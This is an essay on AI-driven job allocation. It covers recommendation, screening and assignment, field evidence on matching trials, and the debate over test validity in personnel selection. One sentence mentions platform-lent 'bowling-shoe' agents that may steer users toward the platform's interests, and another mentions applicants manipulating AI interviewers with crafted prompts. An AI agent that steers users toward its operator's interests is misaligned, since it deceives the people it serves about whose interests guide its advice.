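# Should AI Systems Allocate People to Jobs, and Who Should Answer for It?

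## What it means for an AI to allocate people to jobs

AI job allocation is the use of artificial intelligence to match workers to occupations or vacancies, based on what a system can learn about their abilities, character and wishes. Most people still find work by looking for it, and most employers fill a post by choosing among those who apply. Software is now used at nearly every stage of that process. *Artificial intelligence and labour market matching*, a working paper from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), describes AI tools used by private recruiters, public and private employment services and online job boards. Some write job descriptions or schedule interviews, while others shortlist applicants or analyse a candidate's face and voice during the interview.

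People use the word "matching" both for tools that schedule interviews and for tools that decide who gets one. These are very different for the applicant, because a tool that decides who gets an interview has more power over them.

### Recommendation, screening, assignment

In *recommendation*, a system suggests jobs to a worker, or candidates to an employer, and people remain free to ignore the suggestions. For example, a bookkeeper who gets an email from a job site listing five openings can delete it without consequence.

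In *screening*, a system scores, ranks or rejects applicants for an employer. Suppose a supermarket chain receives 900 applications for 20 posts, and its software rejects 800 of them before a manager reads any. Those 800 applicants cannot ignore the result and may never learn that a machine produced it, but they can still apply to other employers.

In *assignment*, the system decides who gets which job, and people either cannot refuse or face a penalty for refusing. For example, an army tests its conscripts, and a program sends one to train as a mechanic and another as a cook. An employment office also runs an assignment system if it cuts the benefits of anyone who declines the job its software picked, even if it calls these jobs "suggestions" in its letters. The *allocator* is whoever runs such a system, whether a state, a profession, an employer or a platform.

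Whether an AI system recommends candidates or rejects them depends as much on how people use its output as on the software. A ranked list is a recommendation if the recruiter reads all of it. If the recruiter reads only the top ten, the ranking alone eliminates everyone below them.

A second distinction, which applies at each of these degrees, is between filling a vacancy and choosing an occupation. An employer filling a vacancy wants to find the person who would do one job best, usually within weeks. A school leaver choosing an occupation has hundreds of kinds of work to consider, most of which need training, and the choice may last for decades. A test that ranks applicants well for one job can be useless to the school leaver, who needs to compare many jobs.

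### Traits, wishes and scores

A *trait* is a fairly stable characteristic of a person, such as conscientiousness (being careful, organised and dependable), skill at picturing objects in space, or an interest in working with animals. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires or tests built for the purpose. An *inferred trait* is a system's estimate of a trait from data the person produced while doing something else, such as writing emails, speaking on video or playing a game.

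A *preference* is what someone wants, expressed as a ranking. For example, a person might prefer teaching to selling, and selling to driving. Traits and preferences can conflict, as when someone has every trait of a good accountant but dreads the work.

A system can use either kind of information to compute a *score*, a number that stands for how well a person suits a job. Researchers commonly test the score by comparing it with what happens later and reporting a *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A correlation of 0 means that a straight-line formula can't use one quantity to help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it can predict the other exactly.

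Intermediate correlations are easy to misread. If scores and later performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, hiring the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants picks the better performer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At a correlation of 0.5, it does so about 67% of the time. These odds are a good deal of help to an employer who hires thousands of people, but very little help to one person deciding whether to become a nurse.

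### What people have proposed

Some systems already recommend jobs from personality profiles. *Generating Job Recommendations Based on User Personality and Gallup Tests* (2025) describes one for graduates, which several companies and hundreds of candidates use on a job platform in Kazakhstan. Each candidate fills in CliftonStrengths, a commercial questionnaire from the polling firm Gallup that covers 34 "themes" such as Analytical, Empathy and Achiever. Separately, the language model GPT-4, instructed to act as a career counsellor, uses a job's title, sector and industry to rank the 34 themes by their importance for that job. The system turns the ranking into weights, measures the distance between the candidate's profile and the job's, theme by theme, and lists the closest fits. One version counts gaps in the important themes more heavily.

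In this design, the candidate's traits come from a questionnaire, but the themes matched to each job, such as Strategic for consulting, are guesses generated by a language model. The developers worried about bias in these guesses, so they rescale any theme whose accumulated weight passes 100 to keep a single theme from dominating. This adjustment does not compare men with women, or any other groups of candidates, so it cannot show that the recommendations treat them alike.

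The same paper describes an earlier engine, JobFit, which uses the Big Five, psychologists' standard set of broad personality dimensions. JobFit compares an applicant's personality with those of people who already hold the job, and treats similarity as a sign that the applicant would likely be satisfied in it. That inference is risky because the people in a job today are those whom past employers picked and who were able to stay, and some are neither good at it nor happy in it.

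In September 2025, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced an OpenAI Jobs Platform on which AI would pair employers' needs with workers' skills and produce "perfect matches". In the announcement, *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* (Simo, 2025), she also promised separate help for local businesses and local governments, and a scheme to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. OpenAI's blueprint *AI at Work* (2025), published a month later, also covered the choice of occupation. It suggested that AI could analyse transferable abilities to show a warehouse supervisor a way into logistics management, or a retail worker a way into digital marketing.

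Simo gave no launch date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans Jobs Platform, Certification Program for AI Roles* (2025) put the launch in 2026, and Fortune (2025) reported a spokesperson's estimate of mid-2026. OpenAI opened its first certification courses in December 2025, but it is less clear whether the platform has launched. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no launch between 25 June and 30 October 2026, but they cover only ChatGPT, so a separate product could have opened without appearing there. ChatGPT itself has gained a job search, which only recommends jobs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a career platform*, it shows live listings from Indeed, Upwork and elsewhere, chosen to fit the user's experience, skills and goals, and the user then applies on the original site.

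In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, meaning programs that act on a person's behalf, make new kinds of market practical by making it easier to find out what people want. One such market would use deferred acceptance, a procedure from 1962 that takes ranked lists from both sides and returns a *stable* matching, in which no worker and employer would both prefer each other to what they got. The economists think many labour markets could benefit from it, but nobody can rank 5,000 vacancies, and few employers could rank 5,000 applicants. So platforms use simple recommendation instead, and tend to show everyone the same "best" options, which leaves many people unmatched.

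Shahidi and colleagues propose that both sides describe what they want in ordinary language and that AI derive full rankings from the descriptions. They expect agents to eventually discover preferences that people have not put into words. Their example is a house-hunting assistant that notices a buyer keeps favouring homes with large windows near parks, and asks about it. The question gives the buyer a chance to say no, which they would not have if the system used the same data to rank houses without asking.

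The chapter argues about what agents would make possible, but it reports no labour market run this way. It acknowledges that the rankings could go wrong because people may fail to say what they want, and the agent may misread what they do say. Shahidi and colleagues add that small errors do more damage when a choice has many dimensions. They contrast selling a house, where price and speed are nearly all that matters, with buying one, where dozens of things matter. Taking a job looks much more like buying a house than selling one.

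### The limiting case

None of these proposals asks for a system that infers both people's traits and their wishes and then binds them to the result. Full assignment by inferred traits is the limiting case, the point that the others would reach if they stopped asking and stopped taking no for an answer. A small invented example shows how far it lies from the economists' market. Ana and Ben are looking for work, and there is one post in nursing and one in surveying. A system predicts how well each would perform, out of ten:

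| | Nursing | Surveying |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 |
| Ben | 7 | 3 |

A recommender suggests nursing to both Ana and Ben and leaves them to compete. Suppose that Ana wants to be a nurse and that both employers rank the applicants by these scores. Deferred acceptance gives Ana the nursing job, because she and the hospital are each other's first choice, and gives Ben the surveying post, for a predicted total of 12. An allocator that maximizes only total predicted performance sends Ana to surveying and Ben to nursing, for a total of 15. Predicted output rises by a quarter, but Ana loses a job that she wanted, was best at and would have won.

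The case for letting a machine do that needs more than good predictions. The seven premises below reconstruct that case. Each of the proposals above relies on some of them, but none asserts all seven.

1. Many people hold jobs that suit them badly, and better matching would do much good.
2. Traits predict who will do well, and be content, in which occupation.
3. AI can infer those traits, and people's wishes, accurately.
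4. Its errors fall fairly.
5. Nobody can profitably game the assignment.
6. People have reason to accept it.
7. Someone answers for its mistakes.

The conclusion is that an AI should decide who does which job. Weaker conclusions, such as that an AI should advise people about jobs, need less support.

Recommendation depends on premises 2 and 3 only in a modest form. The suggestions have to improve on what the person would have found alone, and a bad one leads only to a deleted email or a wasted afternoon. Recommendation also depends partly on premise 4, because people can't apply for jobs they never see. A site that showed care work to women and surveying to men would do harm even though users were free to ignore it. Gaming by workers is a smaller worry, because someone who lies to an adviser mostly gets worse advice. A greater concern is whose interests the adviser serves. Shahidi and colleagues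 distinguish an agent that users bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends out and may use to steer them towards its own interests. Premise 6 is barely relevant, and premise 7 requires little beyond what people expect of any product that gives advice.

Premises 2 to 4 matter more in screening, because an error now denies someone a job they asked for. Screening also gives applicants a motive to cheat. Shahidi and colleagues warn that candidates might manipulate AI interviewers with carefully worded prompts. They add that even honest applicants can overwhelm employers when AI makes tailored applications nearly effortless to write, which makes it harder to choose well among them.

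Assignment needs every premise, and it needs premise 2 to specify "in which occupation", which the other two degrees often don't require. If Ben had scored 6 as a surveyor instead of 3, Ana would have beaten him by two points in both jobs, and both arrangements would have totalled 15. An employer can use a trait that helps equally in every job to decide whom to hire, but an allocator can't use it to decide who should do which job. An allocator has to know how well each person would do in different jobs, including jobs that person has never tried.

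The strict form of Premise 5 also applies to assignment. Economists call a procedure *strategy-proof* when no participant can do better by misreporting their preferences. Deferred acceptance has this property for the side that makes the offers. An allocator that infers wishes and traits from behaviour can encourage people to misreport through how they behave. If Ana learns that a high surveying score will keep her from getting the nursing post, it makes sense for her to do badly on anything that looks like surveying.

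Only assignment needs premise 6 at full strength. Ana can ignore a recommendation, and if one hospital rejects her she can apply to another. Once the allocator's decision is binding, she is owed a reason to accept it that still holds when the decision goes against her. Philosophers call a decider who can offer such a reason *legitimate*. Premise 7 also matters more under assignment, because a person who cannot leave can only complain or appeal. *Accountability* here means that an identified party must explain the decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Shahidi and colleagues say it is contested whether the blame should fall on the person who delegates to an AI, the person who acts on its output, or the firm that built or deployed it. OpenAI wants humans to "stay responsible for important and consequential decisions". Full assignment could meet that standard only if some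 person had the time and authority to change a match before it took effect.

Premise 1 matters at every degree because it determines how much there is to gain. If most people already hold jobs close to the best they could do, even a flawless allocator would add little, and Ana would be giving up nursing for almost no gain.

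## What better matching could gain

*Mismatch* is the gap between the jobs people hold and the jobs in which they would do better or be happier. One cause is *search friction*, the time, effort and ignorance that keep a worker from finding a suitable vacancy. For example, a baker may not know that a hospital kitchen two towns away needs staff, and a good recommender could tell them. Another cause is a barrier, such as an employer who refuses to hire women or a course that costs too much. Matching software can do little about barriers, and it may learn to treat their effects as facts about people.

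The best-known estimate of the losses from mismatch mostly concerns barriers that kept people out of certain jobs. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. Talent for medicine and law is unlikely to have shifted between groups in fifty years, so Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) infer that many gifted women and Black men were doing other work in 1960. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* uses a Roy model, in which each person has a different talent for each occupation and chooses the one that offers them most. Depending on the version of the model, better use of talent explains 20% to 40% of the growth in market output per person over the period.

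This is good evidence that putting people in the wrong occupations can be enormously expensive, but it is weaker evidence for an AI allocator, because no matching system produced the gain. Software trained on data about doctors in 1960 would have learned that they were mostly white men, and would have recommended medicine mostly to white men. Field studies of hiring and job search come closer to showing how much of the remaining mismatch better information could fix.

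### Choosing among applicants

Even a fairly crude test can improve on managers' judgement. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that filled the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work, in which the median worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced an online questionnaire on technical skills, personality, reasoning and responses to job scenarios, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Sites adopted the test at different times, which let the economists estimate that it lengthened workers' stays by about 25%.

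Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The economists counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which suggests that they weren't spotting something useful that the test had missed. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation above the average was associated with stays about 6% shorter. When managers hired a red applicant first and a better-rated one from the same pool in a later month, the greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer.

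These results favour limiting managers' discretion, at least in this kind of work. The economists did not randomly assign discretion, and they saw hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which green applicants turned the job down. Such refusals are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it held where green applicants outnumbered the posts. Managers also did not seem to be giving up long stays for faster workers, since exceptions brought no sizeable improvement in output per hour where the firms recorded it. But people did these jobs alone, and the managers who hired them generally did not later supervise them. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private impressions may be worth more in skilled and complex jobs.

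An AI can also gather the information and leave the decision to a person. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 40,103 of 67,056 eligible applications to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human interviewer, and let the remaining applicants choose. The AI told applicants it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the humans. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardized test, then decided whether to make an offer.

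| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still in the job a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Only 15% of the company's recruiters had expected AI interviews to produce more offers. They probably did so because the AI was more thorough. Half of its interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Recruiters gave the people it interviewed fewer low scores and more medium ones, while the share of high scores stayed the same.

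About 82% of those who started were still there a month later, whichever interviewer they had (the bottom row divided by the one above it). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that, among people who accepted an offer and started, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay. In the paper, however, that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up. So the AI interviews put more people into jobs without lowering the quality of the match, but the people hired through them did not stay longer once they started. The abstract of the 2026 version, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel), adds that the productivity of hired workers did not fall.

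When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. But 5% of those assigned to it ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical faults affected 7% of its interviews. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as interviews conducted by people. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, notes that the result comes from one company, one country and one type of job.

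Résumé screening may offer larger gains, although the evidence is less direct. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses past applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science to compare the firm's human screeners with two algorithms that choose whom to interview. The first, an ordinary algorithm, picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second, an exploring algorithm, also gives credit for uncertainty. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, it picks the one whose prediction rests on less data, because interviewing that person improves later predictions more.

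| Who chooses the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The firm never used either algorithm, so the figures for them are estimates. There were no interview results for applicants the firm didn't interview, and the economists instead used the results of similar applicants it did interview. Being hired also reflects the firm's own judgment, which could be wrong. For a small group of people with performance ratings, though, the algorithms' scores followed the ratings more closely than the scores from a model trained to copy the human screeners.

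Exploration does little harm when a mistake wastes only one interview. An allocator would also have to explore, or it would never learn how people like Ben do in jobs that such people have never held. But its experiments would take up months or years of someone's working life, and that person might not have agreed to take part.

### Advice to people out of work

A recommender for job seekers is meant to reduce friction, often by pointing out occupations they had not considered. *Providing advice to jobseekers at low cost* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2019) reports an early trial in which about 300 job seekers were invited to search for real jobs in twelve weekly sessions, and half of them received tailored suggestions. Interviews rose by more than 40% on average, but the trial was too small to show whether more people found work.

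The same economists then tested the idea on people with much poorer prospects. *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022) reports a trial with 800 job seekers in north-west England who had been out of work for more than five years on average. More than half had some form of disability. When someone searched for an occupation, the site added up to ten others that workers often move into from it or that need similar skills. The share who found a job lasting at least six months and the share who reached an earnings threshold each rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, a gain of 20% to 40% on a low base, at almost no cost per extra person. These results are uncertain, because both effects were statistically significant only at the loose 10% level, and they narrowly missed even that when the economists included about 600 eligible people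 who never used the site.

A Swedish trial was much larger than the British ones. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) built a recommender for the country's largest job board, using only data on clicks, and tested it on 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. If two people had opened many of the same advertisements, the system showed each of them vacancies that the other had viewed. Over six months, employment was 0.65% higher among those who saw recommendations, which means six or seven more people in work for every 1,000 who would have been employed without the recommender. The effects were about twice as large for young, unemployed and less educated workers.

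More targeted advice seems to do better. For *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025) wrote to people looking for work in occupations with few vacancies per job seeker. The message suggested other occupations and compared their prospects. Among unemployed people in the weakest markets, employment, hours and income were 5% to 6% higher after 18 months.

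Designers of such systems still have to decide what to put at the top of the list. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, worked out a rule and tested it with the French public employment service. Let *p* be the chance that an application succeeds. Let *Δ* be the job's surplus, meaning how much better it is than a job that would only just be worth applying for at that *p*. (The worse the odds, the better a job has to be, since applying takes effort and rejection hurts.) The value to a job seeker of seeing the vacancy is then

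value = *p* × *σ* × ln(1 + e^(*Δ*/*σ*))

where *σ* measures how much tastes vary in ways the system cannot observe. Set *σ* to 1 and compare two invented jobs. A glamorous one with *p* = 0.05 and *Δ* = 2 is worth about 0.11. A decent one with *p* = 0.5 and *Δ* = 0.5 is worth about 0.49, more than four times as much. Yet the same model predicts that the job seeker would apply for the glamorous job 88% of the time and for the decent one 62% of the time. A system that ranks jobs by predicted applications would put the wrong one first.

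In two randomized experiments, French job seekers responded better to rankings that combined hiring chances with signs of what they wanted. By the model's own measure of welfare, a ranking close to the formula did best, but one trained on applications did almost as well, so the mistake in the example may be small in practice. Bied and colleagues designed the experiments to compare rankings, not to test whether wide use would put more people into work.

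### When thousands get the same advice

The formula treats *p* as fixed for a given person and vacancy, but *p* also depends on who else applies, and a popular recommender changes who applies.

Suppose a store closes and 12 shop assistants lose their jobs. Local warehouses have 10 vacancies and 4 applicants. School kitchens also have 10 vacancies and 4 applicants, but pay slightly less. If only one shop assistant is advised to try the warehouses, she is one of five applicants for 10 posts and is hired. If all 12 get the same advice, 16 people compete for those 10 posts. Six of them end up without a job, while six kitchen posts stay empty. Sending six shop assistants to the warehouses and six to the kitchens would fill all 20 posts. The advice would have worked for any one shop assistant but fails when all 12 follow it, a problem that economists call *congestion*.

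In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) tested online job search advice among everyone receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark, about 92,000 people. They placed the advice on a web page that recipients had to visit every week. Some people saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they had listed, some saw suggestions of other occupations, and some saw both. The share of people who got advice also varied across regions, by design. In regions where less than half got advice, those who did worked and earned 8.5% to 9.5% more over the following year than those who didn't. In regions where more than three quarters got advice, this advantage disappeared.

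This happened because, in the regions with the most advice, advised job seekers applied for occupations where they competed more with one another. The system drew its suggestions from the five most common moves out of each occupation, so people with similar backgrounds saw similar lists. People without advice did no worse, and may have gained a little as rivals applied elsewhere.

In Sweden, by contrast, congestion hardly mattered. Le Barbanchon and colleagues estimate that recommendations raised employment in the recommended jobs by about 2%. The extra applications alone would have raised it by 3.1%, but they succeeded less often than the ones people would have sent anyway, which reduced the gain by about one percentage point. Congestion reduced it by only about 0.05 points. The Swedish system recommended particular vacancies instead of whole occupations, and its lists differed from person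 to person. It also raised total clicks by only 0.4%. Its effects were larger for vacancies that few other people were looking at.

The 2025 trial in crowded occupations is harder to interpret. According to an earlier draft by Belot, de Koning and colleagues, two thirds of the registered job seekers in those occupations got the advice, and it still helped them. Steering people out of a crowded occupation should harm other job seekers less than steering them into a popular one. But comparing advised with unadvised people in the crowded occupations cannot show who lost out in the occupations that people moved into.

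Congestion is the main efficiency argument for coordinating job seekers, which ordinary recommendation does not do. A system with everyone's details can work out that six of the shop assistants should try the kitchens, while no shop assistant could work this out alone. This does not by itself justify compulsion, because the system could instead split its advice, show how many people have already applied, or move crowded vacancies down the list. Assignment would add something only if people ignored the split advice, and some would, because warehouses pay more. Even then, the six who failed to get a warehouse post could apply to the kitchens next month. In this town a binding allocator would save some weeks of unemployment, but six people would lose the chance to compete for the job they preferred.

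### Placing refugees

The closest existing case of assignment by predicted outcome is refugee resettlement, which assigns people to places instead of occupations. Governments and resettlement agencies often decide where a refugee will first live, and the same person may find work easily in one town and not in another. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past arrivals in the United States and Switzerland to estimate each person's chance of employment in each location. A second step assigns families to locations to maximize total expected employment without exceeding any location's capacity.

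In simulations on past refugee arrivals, employment was roughly 40% higher than under officials' actual placements in the United States and roughly 70% higher in Switzerland. Even half that gain in real placements would be well above the gains in the Swedish and Danish trials of job advice, and about as large as the uncertain gain among the long-term unemployed in Britain. But the simulated gains are predictions about placements that never happened. They also depend on the assumption, which failed in Denmark, that a person's chances of finding work in a town stay the same after the algorithm sends more people with the same skills there.

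Refugee placement is also an unusually easy case for an allocator. Officials were already deciding where these people would live, often with little information about their job prospects, so the algorithm would replace an official's choice and not the refugee's own. Most workers choose for themselves, and they know things about their own lives that no placement officer does. An allocator would have to beat that choice, which is a harder test. (Later designs combine the predictions with what refugees say they want, a kind of mechanism that belongs with the discussion of preferences.)

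### Outcomes left unmeasured

The main outcomes in these studies are offers, hours, earnings and time in the job, not job satisfaction. Time in the job is a poor measure of satisfaction because people stay in jobs they dislike when they have nowhere else to go, and leave decent jobs for better ones. In the Philippine experiment, people who left voluntarily did so mainly to take another job, return to education or attend to family duties.

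The follow-up periods are also short for a decision about an occupation. Jabarian and Henkel's main measure of a good match was whether the worker stayed in the job for one month, and the longest advice trial reports results at 18 months. Someone who moves into an occupation with plenty of vacancies may earn more in the first year but less in the tenth than if they had waited for work in their old one. A system tuned to these short-term outcomes would count such a move as a success.

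Most of the studies also provide little evidence about the people who lost out. Belot and colleagues acknowledge that their British trial cannot show whether a job gained by one person was lost by another. They argue that the intervention could be worthwhile even if it did shift jobs between people, because someone who has been out of work for a few weeks will usually find another job sooner than someone who has been out of work for years. In the Philippines, applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so a competitor might have hired some of the extra recruits a few days later. In résumé screening, when the number of interviews is fixed, each applicant an algorithm adds to the interview list displaces another, and the estimated hiring rates do not include what happened to the displaced applicant.

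## Fit between people and occupations, and how well tests predict it

Premise 2 is that people's traits predict which occupations they will do well in and be content in. Psychologists have studied parts of this claim for decades, using tests built to measure those traits. Their results show how well an allocator could predict people's fit with occupations if it measured traits as well as good tests do.

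"Fit" can mean that someone performs well in a job, enjoys it or stays in it, and people often do one without the others. A paramedic may be excellent at the work but hate the night shifts and leave after two years. Most of the research concerns performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating.

### Predicting performance

To estimate a test's validity, researchers give it to workers or applicants and correlate their scores with ratings of their work. A *meta-analysis* pools many such studies. A 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter was the standard reference for more than twenty years. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that many of its figures were too high. The old and new estimates in the table come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang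 and colleagues, 2023).

| Measure | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Above-median scorers who perform above the median (2022 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Vocational interests | 0.10 | 0.24 | 58% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

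In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on a common scale. For a work sample, the applicant does part of the job, such as welding a joint. General ability tests consist of reasoning problems, often with words, numbers or shapes.

The last column assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. The share is then ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation, so a useless test (*r* = 0) would give 50%. At a correlation of 0.3, about 60% of the people in the top half on the test are also in the top half in performance. The other 40% are in the bottom half, which is a lot of mistakes if the test decides what people do for a living.

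These averages also hide wide variation. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of estimated values runs from 0.18 to 0.66. Sackett and colleagues suggest that some of this variation comes from how carefully employers design the interviews, and some from differences between jobs. An allocator covering hundreds of occupations would need to identify where its predictions were good and where they were nearly worthless.

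Combining measures helps. By Sackett and colleagues' estimates, a set of six measures would reach a validity of 0.61. Dropping the ability test from the set would lower that only to 0.56, whereas under the older estimates it would have lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.46. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* likewise concludes that leaving ability tests out generally costs little or no validity. (Employers have a reason to try, because ability tests also show large average differences between Black and white applicants.)

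Several of the best measures are no use to someone choosing a first occupation. Work samples and job knowledge tests suit people who have already learned the job, so a school leaver can't take a work sample in surveying. An allocator would have to rely mostly on tests of ability, personality and interests, which have lower average validities than structured interviews.

Better measurement may not help much either. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* argues that existing tests can already account for most of the variation in performance ratings that most selection systems could possibly predict. Much of the remaining variation presumably depends on things no test of the applicant could capture, such as a good supervisor or a sick child. If so, an AI that measured traits more precisely would face much the same limit.

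### Why the estimates fell

Suppose a bank tests 200 applicants and hires the 100 with the highest scores. It can rate the work of only those 100. Because their scores are similar, other influences explain more of the differences in their performance. This makes the correlation between test scores and performance lower than it would have been among all 200, an effect called *range restriction*.

Researchers correct for it with a ratio, *U*, which is the spread of scores among applicants (their standard deviation) divided by the spread among the people hired. The simplest formula is

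corrected *r* = *U* × *r* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

If the bank hires the top half on the test alone, *U* is about 1.67, and an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.32. Researchers make a separate correction for noise in the ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Sackett and colleagues generally put the reliability of ratings at 0.6, so this correction raises correlations by nearly 30%. Both sides of the dispute accept it but disagree about the correction for range restriction.

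Researchers can usually calculate *U* only where an employer tested applicants and then used the scores to hire. In about 80% of validity studies, researchers instead test current employees, who were hired by another method, such as an interview. That method narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that it correlates with the test. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if the correlation is 0.5 or less, and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten, the spread of test scores shrinks by no more than about 10%. These studies therefore need little correction, but earlier meta-analyses often applied the large correction appropriate for the other 20%.

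One European meta-analysis of ability tests covered 120 studies but could estimate *U* for only 20 of them. It applied the average from those 20, 1.61, to all 120, even though 78% of the studies had tested current employees. Together with the correction for noisy ratings, this raised the estimated validity of ability tests from 0.29 to 0.62.

The well-known figure of 0.51 for ability came from a different calculation. In 1983, Hunter analysed studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that American employment offices used to refer job seekers to employers. He had no scores for applicants, so he pooled workers from many jobs and used the spread of their scores as the applicants' spread. This gave a *U* of about 1.5. Sackett and colleagues find that figure implausible because the employers in these studies had not used the battery to hire. Where Sackett and colleagues could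 not estimate the correction, they left it out, because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate. Their figure for ability fell to 0.31.

### The critics' reply

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that hiring is not the only thing that narrows the range of scores. Firms also dismiss weak workers and promote strong ones out of the job, and people move into work that suits them. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that if workers in a job vary less than the wider workforce, researchers should correct for the difference whatever its cause. They also accuse Sackett's group of assuming that range restriction was small even though the battery's manual gave the actual spread of scores for every sample.

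They recommend estimates based on a method from Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), who argued that earlier meta-analyses had *under*estimated the validity of ability tests by about 25%. The method makes a big difference:

| Type of job | Observed correlation | After the critics' preferred corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Technical and skilled | 0.26 | 0.66 |
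| Semiskilled | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 0.13 | 0.39 |

More than half of each corrected figure comes from the corrections, so a great deal depends on whether the assumed range restriction is real.

In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues tested this with a newer set of studies of the same battery, covering about 38,000 people. They pooled the workers as Hunter had, then reduced the spread of scores by 10%, because applicants for any one job vary less than the whole workforce. The resulting spread was only 6% wider than the average within a study, compared with about 50% in Hunter's analysis. They also cite Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis of the older studies, which found less range restriction than Hunter had. This is strong evidence against the largest corrections, but other studies may still have needed some correction.

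Other critics dispute the ranking of measures. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* points out that most of the new estimates are not corrected for range restriction. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, add that a measure can rank higher merely because its estimate was corrected and others were not. They also object to comparing interviews with ability, since an interview is a method of measurement and may itself measure ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these concerns are unrelated to their rule for when to omit a correction. A month later, several of the critics contributed to *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), so the field has not reached agreement.

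Recent studies suggest still lower figures for ability tests as employers use them now. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis of 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people, gives an observed correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, also find that the correlation has fallen steeply over time. They attribute the fall to employers' increasing use of degrees as a stand-in for ability. As a result, the applicants for a given job are more alike in ability than they used to be, which makes it harder for a test to distinguish between them.

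This complicates applying the new figures to an allocator. An accountancy firm chooses among people who mostly have similar qualifications, but an allocator placing every school leaver would face a much wider range of ability. Cucina and Hayes similarly defend Hunter in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, arguing that employment offices used the battery to help people choose jobs, so the whole workforce was in effect the applicant pool.

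For an allocator, then, it makes sense to drop the 10% reduction for narrower applicant pools. Without it, the newer studies of the battery imply a *U* of about 1.18, and Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis implies about 1.30. With these values, the formula above raises 0.31 to 0.36 and 0.39 respectively, and Hunter's 1.5 would raise it to 0.44. These results are rough because 0.31 averages studies with different amounts of range restriction. But even using 0.51 instead of 0.31 only raises the expected share of above-median scorers who perform above the median from 60% to 67%.

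### What counts as performance

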